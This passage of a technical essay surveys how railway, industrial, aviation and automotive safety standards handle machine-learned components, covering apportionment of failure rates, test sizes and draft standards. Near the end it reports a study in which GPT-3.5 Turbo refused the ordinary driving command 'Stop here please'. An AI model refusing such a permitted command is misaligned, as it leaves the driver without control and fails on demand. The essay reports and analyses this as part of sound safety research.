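| 3. Risk analysis and evaluation | The hazard that the train does not brake for a person, and how often this may happen |
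| 4. Specification of system requirements | Limits on missed obstacles, false braking and time out of service |
| 5. Architecture and apportionment | A share of each limit for the sensors, computer, detector and brakes |
| 6–8. Design and implementation, manufacture, integration | A trained network, running on the train's computer |
| 9–10. System validation and acceptance | Tests on the line and a safety case |
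| 11. Operation, maintenance and performance monitoring | Records of missed obstacles, and retrained versions |
| 12. Decommissioning | Withdrawal from service |

The standard covers modifications to an accepted system but not the system's unmodified aspects, a distinction that is hard to apply to retraining. If a workshop replaces a brake valve, engineers can say which aspects have stayed the same. Retraining usually changes every weight in a network, so engineers cannot treat any of its behaviour as unmodified until they have tested it again.

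### Where the apportionment stops

In phase 3, the team sets a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable frequency of a hazard. In phase 5, it divides this rate among the subsystems, usually with a fault tree. If any one of several failures can cause the hazard, their rates add up, so each subsystem gets a share of the total. If two independent units $A$ and $B$ must both have failed, the rate is much lower:

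$$\lambda\approx\lambda_A\,\lambda_B\,(T_A+T_B),$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the times for which a failure of each unit goes undetected. Two units that each fail dangerously $10^{-5}$ times per hour, and whose failures come to light within an hour, fail together about $2\times10^{-10}$ times per hour. A subsystem's share then determines its SIL, and with it the measures against systematic failures.

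For the driverless train, suppose the tolerable rate of not braking for an obstacle is $10^{-6}$ per hour, counting only obstacles for which the train had room to stop. If such an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, the train may fail to brake for

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-4}}=1\%$$

of them. The team might divide the 1% like this:

| Part | Share | Basis for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and braking command | 0.01% | Long experience with the same equipment |
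| Sensors, computer and power supply | 0.09% | Failure rates of the parts |
| Recognition of the obstacle | 0.90% | Tests of the trained detector |

Engineers can keep dividing the share for the sensors and computer until they reach parts with known failure rates. A camera that fails $10^{-5}$ times per hour, and whose failures go unnoticed for ten hours, will be out of action for 0.01% of obstacles. Engineers cannot divide the network's 0.90% in the same way, because its layers and weights do not have individual miss rates that add up to the network's miss rate. The apportionment therefore ends with one number for the whole detector, which the team can verify only by testing. Verifying it at 95% confidence requires about 330 independent obstacles without a miss. That many obstacles would take over three million hours to appear on the line, so the team has to stage most of them.

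The team could split this share between a camera network and a lidar that each miss 9% of obstacles. Together they would miss 0.81% of obstacles, but only if their misses are independent.

Assigning a SIL does not help much either. The 2023 railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions artificial intelligence, but Thomas and Conrad find no guidance in it on when engineers may use AI or how to certify it.

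### How good the detector has to be

The 1% figure above came from invented rates, but safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train, also chose 1% as its objective. Other starting points give very different targets.

European railways assess safety-relevant changes under Regulation 402/2013, which allows a risk to be accepted on three grounds: an established code of practice, comparison with a similar system, or an explicit estimate of the risk. Thomas and Conrad find no code of practice for learned perception. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. The remaining options are an explicit risk estimate and comparison with a human driver.

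| Basis | Resulting target |
|---|---|
| Published risk analysis of automated driving functions | SIL 1, rising to SIL 3 in exceptional cases |
| safe.trAIn's risk estimate | Failure on at most 1% of demands |
| Assumed error rate of a driver | At most one error in 1,000 hours |
| Drivers' record with obstacles in good visibility | Prevention of 30% of collisions |

The two targets based on drivers are far apart. A detector that examines ten images a second makes 36 million decisions in 1,000 hours, so if each wrong decision counted as an error, it could make only one in 36 million. The 30% figure comes from a statistical accident study that Thomas and Conrad cite, and it suggests that drivers usually have little chance of seeing an obstacle and stopping in time. A train braking at 0.8 m/s² from 120 km/h needs about 700 metres to stop.

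The 30% figure includes collisions that no observer could have prevented, so it does not imply a 70% miss rate. A fair comparison would count only obstacles that come into view while the train can still stop. Thomas and Conrad conclude that using drivers as a reference needs rethinking, and that better data on drivers and obstacles could substantially lower the targets, if authorities and the public accept them.

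### Two proposals for arguing that the detector is safe

Thomas and Conrad propose "micro-ODDs" to fill the gap below the apportioned number. These are small pieces of the ODD, such as a straight track at dusk in light rain. Each piece gets its own requirement, training images and tests, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its data. They also suggest that methods for explaining a network's output could identify which parts of the network handle each piece. This would restore some of the traceability that a trained model lacks, but they present it as a concept and report no trial. They leave structural coverage unsolved and know of no generally accepted way to measure it for a network.

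They expect these measures to bring a learned component to "basic integrity", the level below SIL 1, or perhaps to an initial integrity level. Most safety-critical uses need more than that, and the system architecture has to provide it. The options they list include a conventional checker alongside the network, different networks whose results the system combines, runtime monitors, and plausibility checks against maps and satellite positions.

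*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn's safety argument, which starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns". These are properties of AI that may harm safety, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. For each concern, the team writes sub-goals for the particular train, sets a measurable requirement, and decides which method to use to meet it and at which stage of development. The development process combines the EN 50126 lifecycle with AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, and generates part of the evidence automatically whenever the model changes.

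The project found usable methods for many of the concerns. It could not show that it had dealt with four:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real images | Any published demonstration that a team has closed the gap sufficiently |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the corner cases in the ODD, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
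| Data drift | Application of existing methods to the train |

These gaps are few but important. For example, a woman carrying a sheet of plywood over a level crossing is a corner case that the team would be unlikely to capture in advance without synthetic images. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss a further concern, concept drift, arguing that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable if new clothing and new kinds of vehicle count as data drift, but data drift is one of the four open concerns.

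Neither paper takes much directly from SOTIF. Thomas and Conrad cite ISO 21448 only as part of the automotive background and expect railways to adapt such approaches in the coming years. Zeller and Schnitzer consider parts of an earlier safety argument about functional insufficiencies in cars reusable, although railway certification has different requirements. SOTIF's systematic search for triggering conditions is close to what safe.trAIn lacked for corner cases, so it may be the part most worth adopting.

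A safety argument based on a list of concerns may also be incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer criticise the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, because nobody can tell whether its large argument is complete, but they acknowledge that lists of concerns do not claim completeness either. They also do not show how the 22 requirements together limit failures to at most 1% of demands. They write that it may be impossible to determine how a concern affects the safety of the whole system, in which case experts have to choose the thresholds.

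### A network that inspects trains

A learned component can endanger passengers even if it only inspects trains. Deutsche Bahn's long-distance subsidiary is developing ARGO, a system to take over part of the visual inspection of high-speed trains. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024), a white paper from the Europe's Rail programme, describes a robot with five cameras that moves underneath a train. Defects are too rare to collect in large numbers, so one option is to train a network on images of intact parts and give each new image an anomaly score based on how much it differs from them. When the paper was written, the robot was a prototype, and analysing its images automatically was still a major challenge.

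If the network gives a cracked part a low score, the train goes back into service with the crack. Walter and Hegemann therefore compare ARGO to an on-board sensor that takes readings at fixed distances. For the same reason, they apply the railway software standard EN 50716 to ARGO's conventional software, although ARGO is neither signalling nor on-board equipment. An independent assessor has to check compliance.

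For the model, the team tried the three grounds for accepting risk in Regulation 402/2013 in turn. A research institute reviewed rulebooks from several industries and found none that covered the whole task. Existing inspection systems in Finland and Switzerland assist staff but do not replace them, so these systems could not serve as a reference. The team therefore used explicit risk estimation to derive safety requirements, which it set out as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation.

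One requirement concerns the labels. Qualified maintenance staff have to provide them, with "uncertain" as a permitted answer, and the project may measure how well they agree using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction is important when defects are rare. If two inspectors each mark 1% of images as defective but share only half of these, they agree on 99% of all images. Chance alone would give 98.02%, so kappa is only 0.49.

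When defects are rare, the team also has to create artificial ones, by editing images or damaging parts on purpose. Walter and Hegemann warn against using the same technique for training and test images, because the network could learn to recognise traces of the technique, which would then raise its test score.

The main comparison with people is to be a shadow experiment, in which ARGO and the inspectors examine the same trains. Imagine that the trains have 100 defects:

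| | Inspector finds it | Inspector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO finds it | 84 | 8 |
| ARGO misses it | 6 | 2 |

ARGO finds 92 defects and the inspectors find 90, but if ARGO replaces the inspectors, six defects that they would have found stay on the trains. Whether the eight defects that only ARGO finds make up for those six depends on what the defects are. Walter and Hegemann suggest that gains might be allowed to offset losses only between functions with the same SIL, but leave the question to future research. The experiment also needs a third, more thorough inspection to reveal the two defects that both missed.

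An inspector and a network with the same miss rate can pose different risks, because inspections are repeated. An inspector who has a 10% chance of missing a given crack at each visit, independently of earlier visits, will miss it three times in a row in one case in 1,000. A frozen network that misses the crack once will probably keep missing it until it has grown enough to look different, because the network is given nearly the same image each time. To measure this effect, the shadow experiment would have to follow individual defects over several inspections.

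### Industrial systems: ISO/IEC TR 5469

Industrial machinery varies too much for a single description of how AI is involved in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, therefore classifies each use in two ways. As a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

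The usage level describes the role of the AI. The examples here concern a factory robot that must stop when a person comes near.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that detects people and stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no such decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
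| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the rule for stopping |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A planner that keeps the robot away from people, so that it needs to stop less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer that counts finished parts |

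The technology class describes how far existing standards can cover the AI. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely with existing functional safety standards. These standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No adequate methods are known for Class III, so TR 5469 offers no way to use it at levels A1 to C. At level D any class is acceptable, because the isolation protects the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

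One component can contain parts that belong to different classes. The software libraries that run the robot's network can be Class I, because reviewers can check them like any other code. The trained model is more likely to be Class II or III, depending on whether the available methods are good enough for the application. A manufacturer might call the person detector Class II because it has test data, a runtime monitor and a second sensor, while an assessor who doubts that the test data represent conditions in the factory might call it Class III.

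TR 5469 observes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. IEC 61508, the general standard, is less strict. The 2010 edition of its software part lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A team that still wants to use it at SIL 2 or above has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The entry concerns software that corrects faults while the system is running, so it does not literally apply to a network that detects people. An assessor may still take it as a sign of the committee's caution.

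### From a report to requirements: ISO/IEC TS 22440

A joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the next step, a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance on the same three cases, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 gives examples.

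ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* reached the committee-draft stage, and voting on the draft closed on 11 April 2026. Work on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* and *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2* formally began on 6 May 2024, their registration date.

For the factory robot, the important change would be that Class II has requirements an assessor can check, instead of only a description. The series is not meant to replace IEC 61508, so the manufacturer would still need a SIL for the stopping function and the usual evidence for its hardware and conventional code.

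### Learning assurance in aviation

Under aviation software standards, engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with the idea of learning assurance, which it developed further in the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024. Learning assurance is a planned set of activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs.

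EASA draws the development process as a W instead of the usual V. Developers first write requirements, including a description of the conditions of use, and then collect and check the data. They plan the training, train the model and verify it, which completes the first V. They then convert the model for the aircraft's computer and verify the converted version. Finally, they check the data and the learning process again, independently of the first check, and confirm that the result meets the original requirements. The process therefore includes steps specific to machine learning, which EN 50126 lacks.

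Learning assurance is one part of EASA's approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA has identified four building blocks for trustworthy AI: initial analysis of the system, assurance, human factors and the reduction of remaining risk.

The guidance also depends on how much the AI does by itself. EASA distinguishes four levels in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization:

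| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The camera that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs would be at level 1. The 2024 issue covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for a ten-week consultation. The proposed issue adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

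In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

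### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show compliance. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has been preparing a document that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe the seventh draft.

The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The new process applies to this constituent, while existing standards continue to apply to the aircraft systems around it and to conventional software and hardware, much as ISO 26262 still covers the parts of a car without AI.

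The committee limits the first issue to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and to functions up to design assurance level C. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level C corresponds to a "major" failure, which might greatly increase the crew's workload. Manufacturers cannot use the document for functions that the safety assessment places at level A or B.

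This cap is understandable given how much operation it takes to demonstrate low failure rates. A major failure is allowed to occur about $10^{-5}$ times per flight hour and a catastrophic one about $10^{-9}$ times. Demonstrating the first rate at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours of failure-free operation, and demonstrating the second takes three billion. The committee gives a broader reason for the cap, to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

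According to the slides, a deployed model is software, and so is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. A model that is correct in this sense could still misread a particular sign every time, so the permitted rate has to come from the safety assessment of the aircraft system.

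Publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

### Approval, evidence and permitted uses

The three sectors differ most in who has to be convinced and in where they draw the line on criticality.

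| | Railways | Industrial machinery | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | An independent assessor, then a railway authority | Often the manufacturer itself, with an outside body for some products | The aviation authority |
| Evidence | An accepted risk under Regulation 402/2013, SIL measures where they fit, and a safety case | SIL measures where they fit, and additional methods for Class II technology | Objectives for data, learning and implementation, graded by assurance level |
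| Permitted uses | No general list, so each project argues its own case | In TR 5469, Classes I and II in any role, and Class III only if isolated from the safety function | In the joint draft, models frozen before use, up to level C |

European law largely keeps this division. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that the AI Act applies directly to motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail systems only to a limited extent, and relies on each sector's laws to take up its requirements. The obligations for AI safety components in products the Act covers directly start on 2 August 2028.

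Only the joint aviation draft sets a formal cap. Under it, a manufacturer could not use the draft's process for a level A function, however good the test results were. A railway team may face a similar limit in practice. Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach a low integrity level at best, so a function with a higher SIL would need conventional components around it.

Whether a use is practical also depends on what the system can do after a rejection. A robot can stop whenever its monitor rejects the camera data, though this reduces production somewhat. A train can usually stop too, but it then blocks the line and may strand passengers in a tunnel. An aircraft in flight has to continue with another source of information or rely on the pilot, so its learned component needs a fallback that works for the rest of the flight.

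## Why the standards state principles and leave the methods open

In most sectors, a team developing a learned component has to make the hard choices itself, such as how many misses to permit and how to show that the network stays within that limit. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that guidelines and standards "only provide high-level principles" and leave the concrete methods to interpretation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) makes a similar complaint about ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published after 2023, describing an "open methodological gap" between what a team must achieve and how it can verify and quantify that.

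### The six difficulties

Bensalem and colleagues list six factors that make it hard to ensure the SOTIF of a learned component:

1. The environment is open and changes over time, which complicates any systematic analysis.
2. Data take over the role of the specification, so teams need a systematic way to collect, clean, label and manage them.
3. Uncertainty in the data or the training can cast doubt on the model's predictions.
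4. Formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, does not scale. Methods that calculate approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems may have millions.
5. Safety requirements for the component can be hard to derive. A learned controller, for example, needs them in the form of rewards that it can be trained on.
6. Development is iterative, and engineers also have to protect the component against transient and permanent faults.

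Some of these difficulties justify vague standards better than others. Data management is a process that a standard can describe in detail, as ISO/PAS 8800 now does. But no standard can prescribe a method for proving large networks safe, because none exists yet.

The fifth difficulty may be worse than the list suggests. Bensalem and colleagues call the requirement for an object detector relatively straightforward because it is an error rate. But in the stop-sign example, detectors with the same 5% per-frame miss rate could miss anywhere from almost no signs to 5% of them.

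### How general the standards are

ISO 21448 leaves the methods open. ISO describes it as "a general argument framework and guidance on measures", and the working draft of the second edition keeps the same wording. EN 50126 sets no RAMS targets, so a railway has to supply its own. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, but ISO states that it does not focus on the details of any specific AI method. BSI describes the document on its project page as industry-specific guidance that will define "a set of safety principles".

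ISO 26262 is more concrete. It has tables of software methods, and its hardware part requires engineers to evaluate how often random failures would violate a safety goal. But its scope excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken, and the draft of the third edition keeps that exclusion. The more general documents therefore still apply when a network misses a pedestrian without any fault.

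The standards' most serious omission is probably a method for deriving each component's limit from the limit for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper finds that ISO 21448 suggests deriving component limits this way but "stays vague" about how to do it.

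The framework illustrates one possible method with a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the uncertainty in such small counts, the estimated miss probabilities are

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1002},\quad p_2=\frac{2}{1002},\quad p_3=\frac{3}{1002}.$$

The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is

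$$p=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, which is 100 times as many.

This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to two of the sensors at once. The true probability of a miss is then about ten times the estimate, but there is a 90% chance that no such pedestrian appears in the 1,000 encounters. BMW's framework includes a separate analysis of dependence between sensors. A committee could easily write the formula into a standard, but it would also need a rule for how much evidence of independence is enough, and there is no accepted rule.

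### Where the complaint is less true now

ISO/PAS 8800 provides much of what was missing in 2023. It has a full clause on data and names the inputs from which a team should derive its AI safety requirements. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, these include the definition of the input space, the safety analyses and any insufficiencies found in operation. In ISO's August 2024 draft, examples of architectural and development measures fill about four of the six pages on choosing AI technology. The section on designing metrics and thresholds is only about a page long.

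ISO's recent *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083) pairs its requirements with "example solutions", such as validating a vehicle by calculating its collision rate. The examples give inexperienced teams a starting point without requiring everyone to use the same method.

Other standards each cover a single method. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on a new ISO standard that gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual tests are trustworthy. These standards help a team apply a method correctly but do not remove its limits. Formal methods, for example, still cannot handle the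 largest networks.

By 2026, the complaint is much less true of the development process than of the criteria for passing. A team can find out from ISO/PAS 8800 what to document about its training images, but not how many missed pedestrians are acceptable or how large a test has to be.

### Why the committees stopped there

The standards probably leave methods open mainly because no accepted evidence shows that a given development measure lowers a network's failure rate by a given amount. Bensalem and colleagues report only a weak correlation between defects and structural coverage measures such as neuron coverage, so higher coverage does not necessarily reveal more faults. Results for training methods are also mixed. In tests by Dong and colleagues on small photographs, adversarial training made a network more robust but less accurate.

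Committees wrote detailed tables of methods for conventional software without such evidence, relying on decades of experience with programs that engineers had reviewed and tested in those ways. Nobody has comparable experience with learned components in safety functions, so this reason for leaving the methods open should weaken as more of these components enter service and manufacturers share their results.

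Acceptable risk also differs between functions. The BMW framework gives the example of a lane-keeping system that steers alongside the driver. A simple limiter caps the steering force, so the driver can usually correct the remaining errors. One failure in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and a manufacturer can check that rate in field tests. The same rate would be far too high for a car without an attentive driver. This justifies not setting one failure rate for all functions, but it does not explain the lack of methods, since IEC 61508 dealt with the same problem for hardware through its integrity levels.

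Machine-learning methods also change faster than standards. ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 and the second in 2018, and the third will not appear before 2027. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki accepted measures such as neuron coverage as a substitute for branch coverage. If ISO had written neuron coverage into that year's edition, car makers would still be measuring it, despite later doubts about it. ISO can revise shorter documents sooner. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, less than 14 months after publishing it.

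The last explanation is that committees work by consensus. According to ISO (2026), a technical committee must reach consensus on a draft, and at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must then approve it. A final draft has to pass a second vote at the same threshold. UL Solutions reports that experts from 17 countries developed ISO/PAS 8800. If one of them had proposed that every pedestrian detector must have a radar beside its camera, companies that use only cameras would have objected, whereas hardly anyone would object to "suitable architectural measures".

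This explanation is an inference from the voting rules, and it is incomplete, because ISO's committees also agreed on the tables in ISO 26262. Committees seem able to agree on detailed rules when their members already use similar methods, which the members do not yet do for trained models.

### The case for fixed rules

If every manufacturer chooses its own methods, the results are hard to compare. One company may report a mean average precision of 0.92 on its own images, and another may report a miss rate of 1 in 6,000 in its own staged tests. A regulator cannot tell from these figures which car is safer, but it could at least rank the cars if both companies used the same test and measure.

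Fixed rules are also easier to audit. An assessor can check whether a team ran 300 independent trials in every listed condition, but needs much more time and skill to judge whether 300 was a sensible number. Assessors with that skill may be scarce, and a manufacturer usually knows more about its network than they do. The manufacturer can hide a weak assumption in an argument of several hundred pages.

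The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, mistakenly gave different limits for the same requirement in its specification and its results tables. The discrepancy would have been easier to spot if a standard had set the limit.

China has chosen a more prescriptive approach. In August 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). A Turkish news report, *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı*, adds that the standard, GB 44721-2026, covers levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires manufacturers to carry out simulation, closed-course and road tests, and sets requirements for activating the system, displaying its status and monitoring whether the driver takes over.

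Besides the tests, manufacturers must keep safety files and show that they manage safety from development to operation, so even a compulsory standard relies partly on arguments and processes. The report cites an assessment by the investment bank Jefferies that these duties favour large car makers and add to the burden on small ones that depend on suppliers.

### The case against them

A fixed test covers only the conditions its writers thought of. Suppose a standard lists 50 conditions and requires 300 failure-free trials in each. If none of those conditions includes people carrying large objects, a manufacturer could pass all 15,000 trials with a network that fails to detect them. ISO 21448 at least requires the manufacturer to search for conditions that are not on any list.

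Developers can also train for a test they know in advance. If the standard specifies a dummy in a grey coat, developers will soon add pictures of it to their training sets, and a perfect score will be little evidence that the system recognises other pedestrians. A single required metric has a similar weakness, as the limit on mean average precision did in the stop-sign example.

Outdated rules are also expensive. A manufacturer with a better method would have to use both it and the required one until the standard's next edition, and might drop the better one to save money.

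These objections apply mainly to rules about methods and pass marks, and much less to rules about what a manufacturer must report. A standard could require the number of misses under each known triggering condition, the number of independent encounters behind each figure, and an account of how the team chose the test cases. Companies could still use any network, monitor or training method, and regulators could compare the figures and see if a company had tested only three people with their arms full. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes such a report, and requiring one seems a more realistic next step than setting a universal limit on missed pedestrians.

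### A test case: language models that drive

ISO 21448 appeared before anyone seriously proposed letting a language model control a car, so language models are a useful test of general standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines Talk2Drive, an open-source program for controlling a car by voice. Speech-recognition software turns the driver's words into text, and a language model chooses a command for the vehicle, such as stopping or changing lanes.

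The researchers spoke 30 commands for each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. They compared each model's choice with the choice made by a simple keyword rule, and measured the delay.

| Model | Same choice as the keyword rule | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
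| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 1.5 km |

The researchers point out that the second column does not measure correctness. The keyword rule and all four models chose a left lane change for "Please speed up". Some individual errors are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please", replying that it could not assist. In another run, the speech recognition returned no text for a command to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a left lane change.

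The researchers then drew up a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation for one hazardous event, delayed steering. They identified two possible causes, latency and poor value alignment, but could not complete the argument for either.

The argument about latency is based on ISO 21448, which sets no response-time limit for language models, but a team can derive one from its hazard analysis. If the car must start braking within one second of a stop command, all four models are too slow on average, and the team can reject them without a special rule for language models. Approving a faster model is harder, because the longest delay matters more than the mean. Even if all 30 responses in a test met the limit, the team could claim only that fewer than about 10% of responses are too slow, and the standard does not specify how small that share must be.

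The researchers also conclude that models that reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. They base this on Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a second Gemini model whose test they abandoned because it was too slow. This is thin evidence about a whole class of models, though the conclusion is reasonable for these two in this setup.

The gap is larger for value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines it as behaviour that matches human values and the "expected human intent of the system". Its short sections on the subject suggest methods such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification and reward modelling. Most of these are difficult for a car maker that buys access to another company's model. The car maker does not control the training data or the training, so it largely cannot use reward modelling. Value specification may consist only of written instructions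 in the prompt, and the researchers note that nobody has shown these to be adequate in a safety-critical system.

This problem goes beyond value alignment. A manufacturer that never sees the data cannot follow the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, which runs from data requirements to a trained model. More detailed training rules would not help, because the manufacturer does not train the model. It would need either evidence from the supplier or a way to argue that the model is safe using external tests and monitors.

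Engineers can also address some of the errors without a theory of human values. A car that refuses to stop has failed on demand, and engineers can write and test a requirement that the function must carry out every stop command. Value alignment becomes important for vaguer requests, such as when a driver says "You drive too aggressively". Several responses may be reasonable, and it is hard to specify in advance which ones are acceptable.

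With 30 commands per model, the study can show that such errors occur but not how often, and the researchers present it that way. Each model also received its own live recordings, so differences in speech recognition affected the results.

The standards' general process was enough to show that these systems are not ready, whereas a list of methods for image detectors would have been useless here. But the process did not show what a car maker would have to do to make such a system acceptable.

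### What the next documents should add

ISO is turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full International Standards and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2*, which ISO still listed as a proposal in March, will contain the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle.

Neither part is likely to satisfy Bensalem and colleagues. Part 2 will deliberately leave the methods open because ISO wants its requirements to apply to any AI technology and any application. ISO leaves later parts to refine them for particular AI methods, such as machine learning.

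Two planned technical reports should be more specific. ISO's working group on safety and AI began work on both on 2 June 2026. The German and British standards bodies, DIN and BSI, both list the first, ISO/TR 25016, as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. DIN lists the second, ISO/TR 25026, as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. It could, for example, explain when mean average precision is misleading and what to measure instead. Manufacturers will be free to ignore both reports, because a technical report sets no requirements. In general functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to go beyond a report and set requirements.

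The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage, as ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The scope still describes a general argument framework, so the new edition will probably add guidance without becoming a set of fixed rules.

Sources disagree about how far the third edition of ISO 26262 has got. According to ISO's entries for *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, Parts 5 (hardware), 8 (supporting processes) and 10 (guidelines), national bodies began a 12-week vote on the draft International Standard on 14 October 2026. But ISO lists Parts 4 and 9 as working drafts on which comments closed on 3 March.

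Outside forecasts also differ. The *Automotive Standards Update* from Omnex, a training and consulting company, forecasts that the draft International Standard will not appear until the last quarter of 2027, with publication in the second quarter of 2028. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027. ISO's October entries are the best guide because they are the most recent and ISO runs the vote. The working-draft entries for Parts 4 and 9 show nothing after March and may be older. If the vote ends in early January 2027 and goes well, publication later that year is plausible.

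Omnex lists the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift, first among the gaps that the ISO 26262 committees need to address. UL also expected updates on AI. However, as long as the standard excludes nominal performance, such updates can cover how a team develops and checks a network, but not how well the network must detect pedestrians.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, a working draft, may eventually help supply some of the missing evidence. It will recommend ways to assess automated vehicles from their safety record after deployment. With comparable records, researchers could start to check whether cars developed with a certain measure have fewer collisions than cars developed without it, but only if manufacturers also disclosed which measures they had used.
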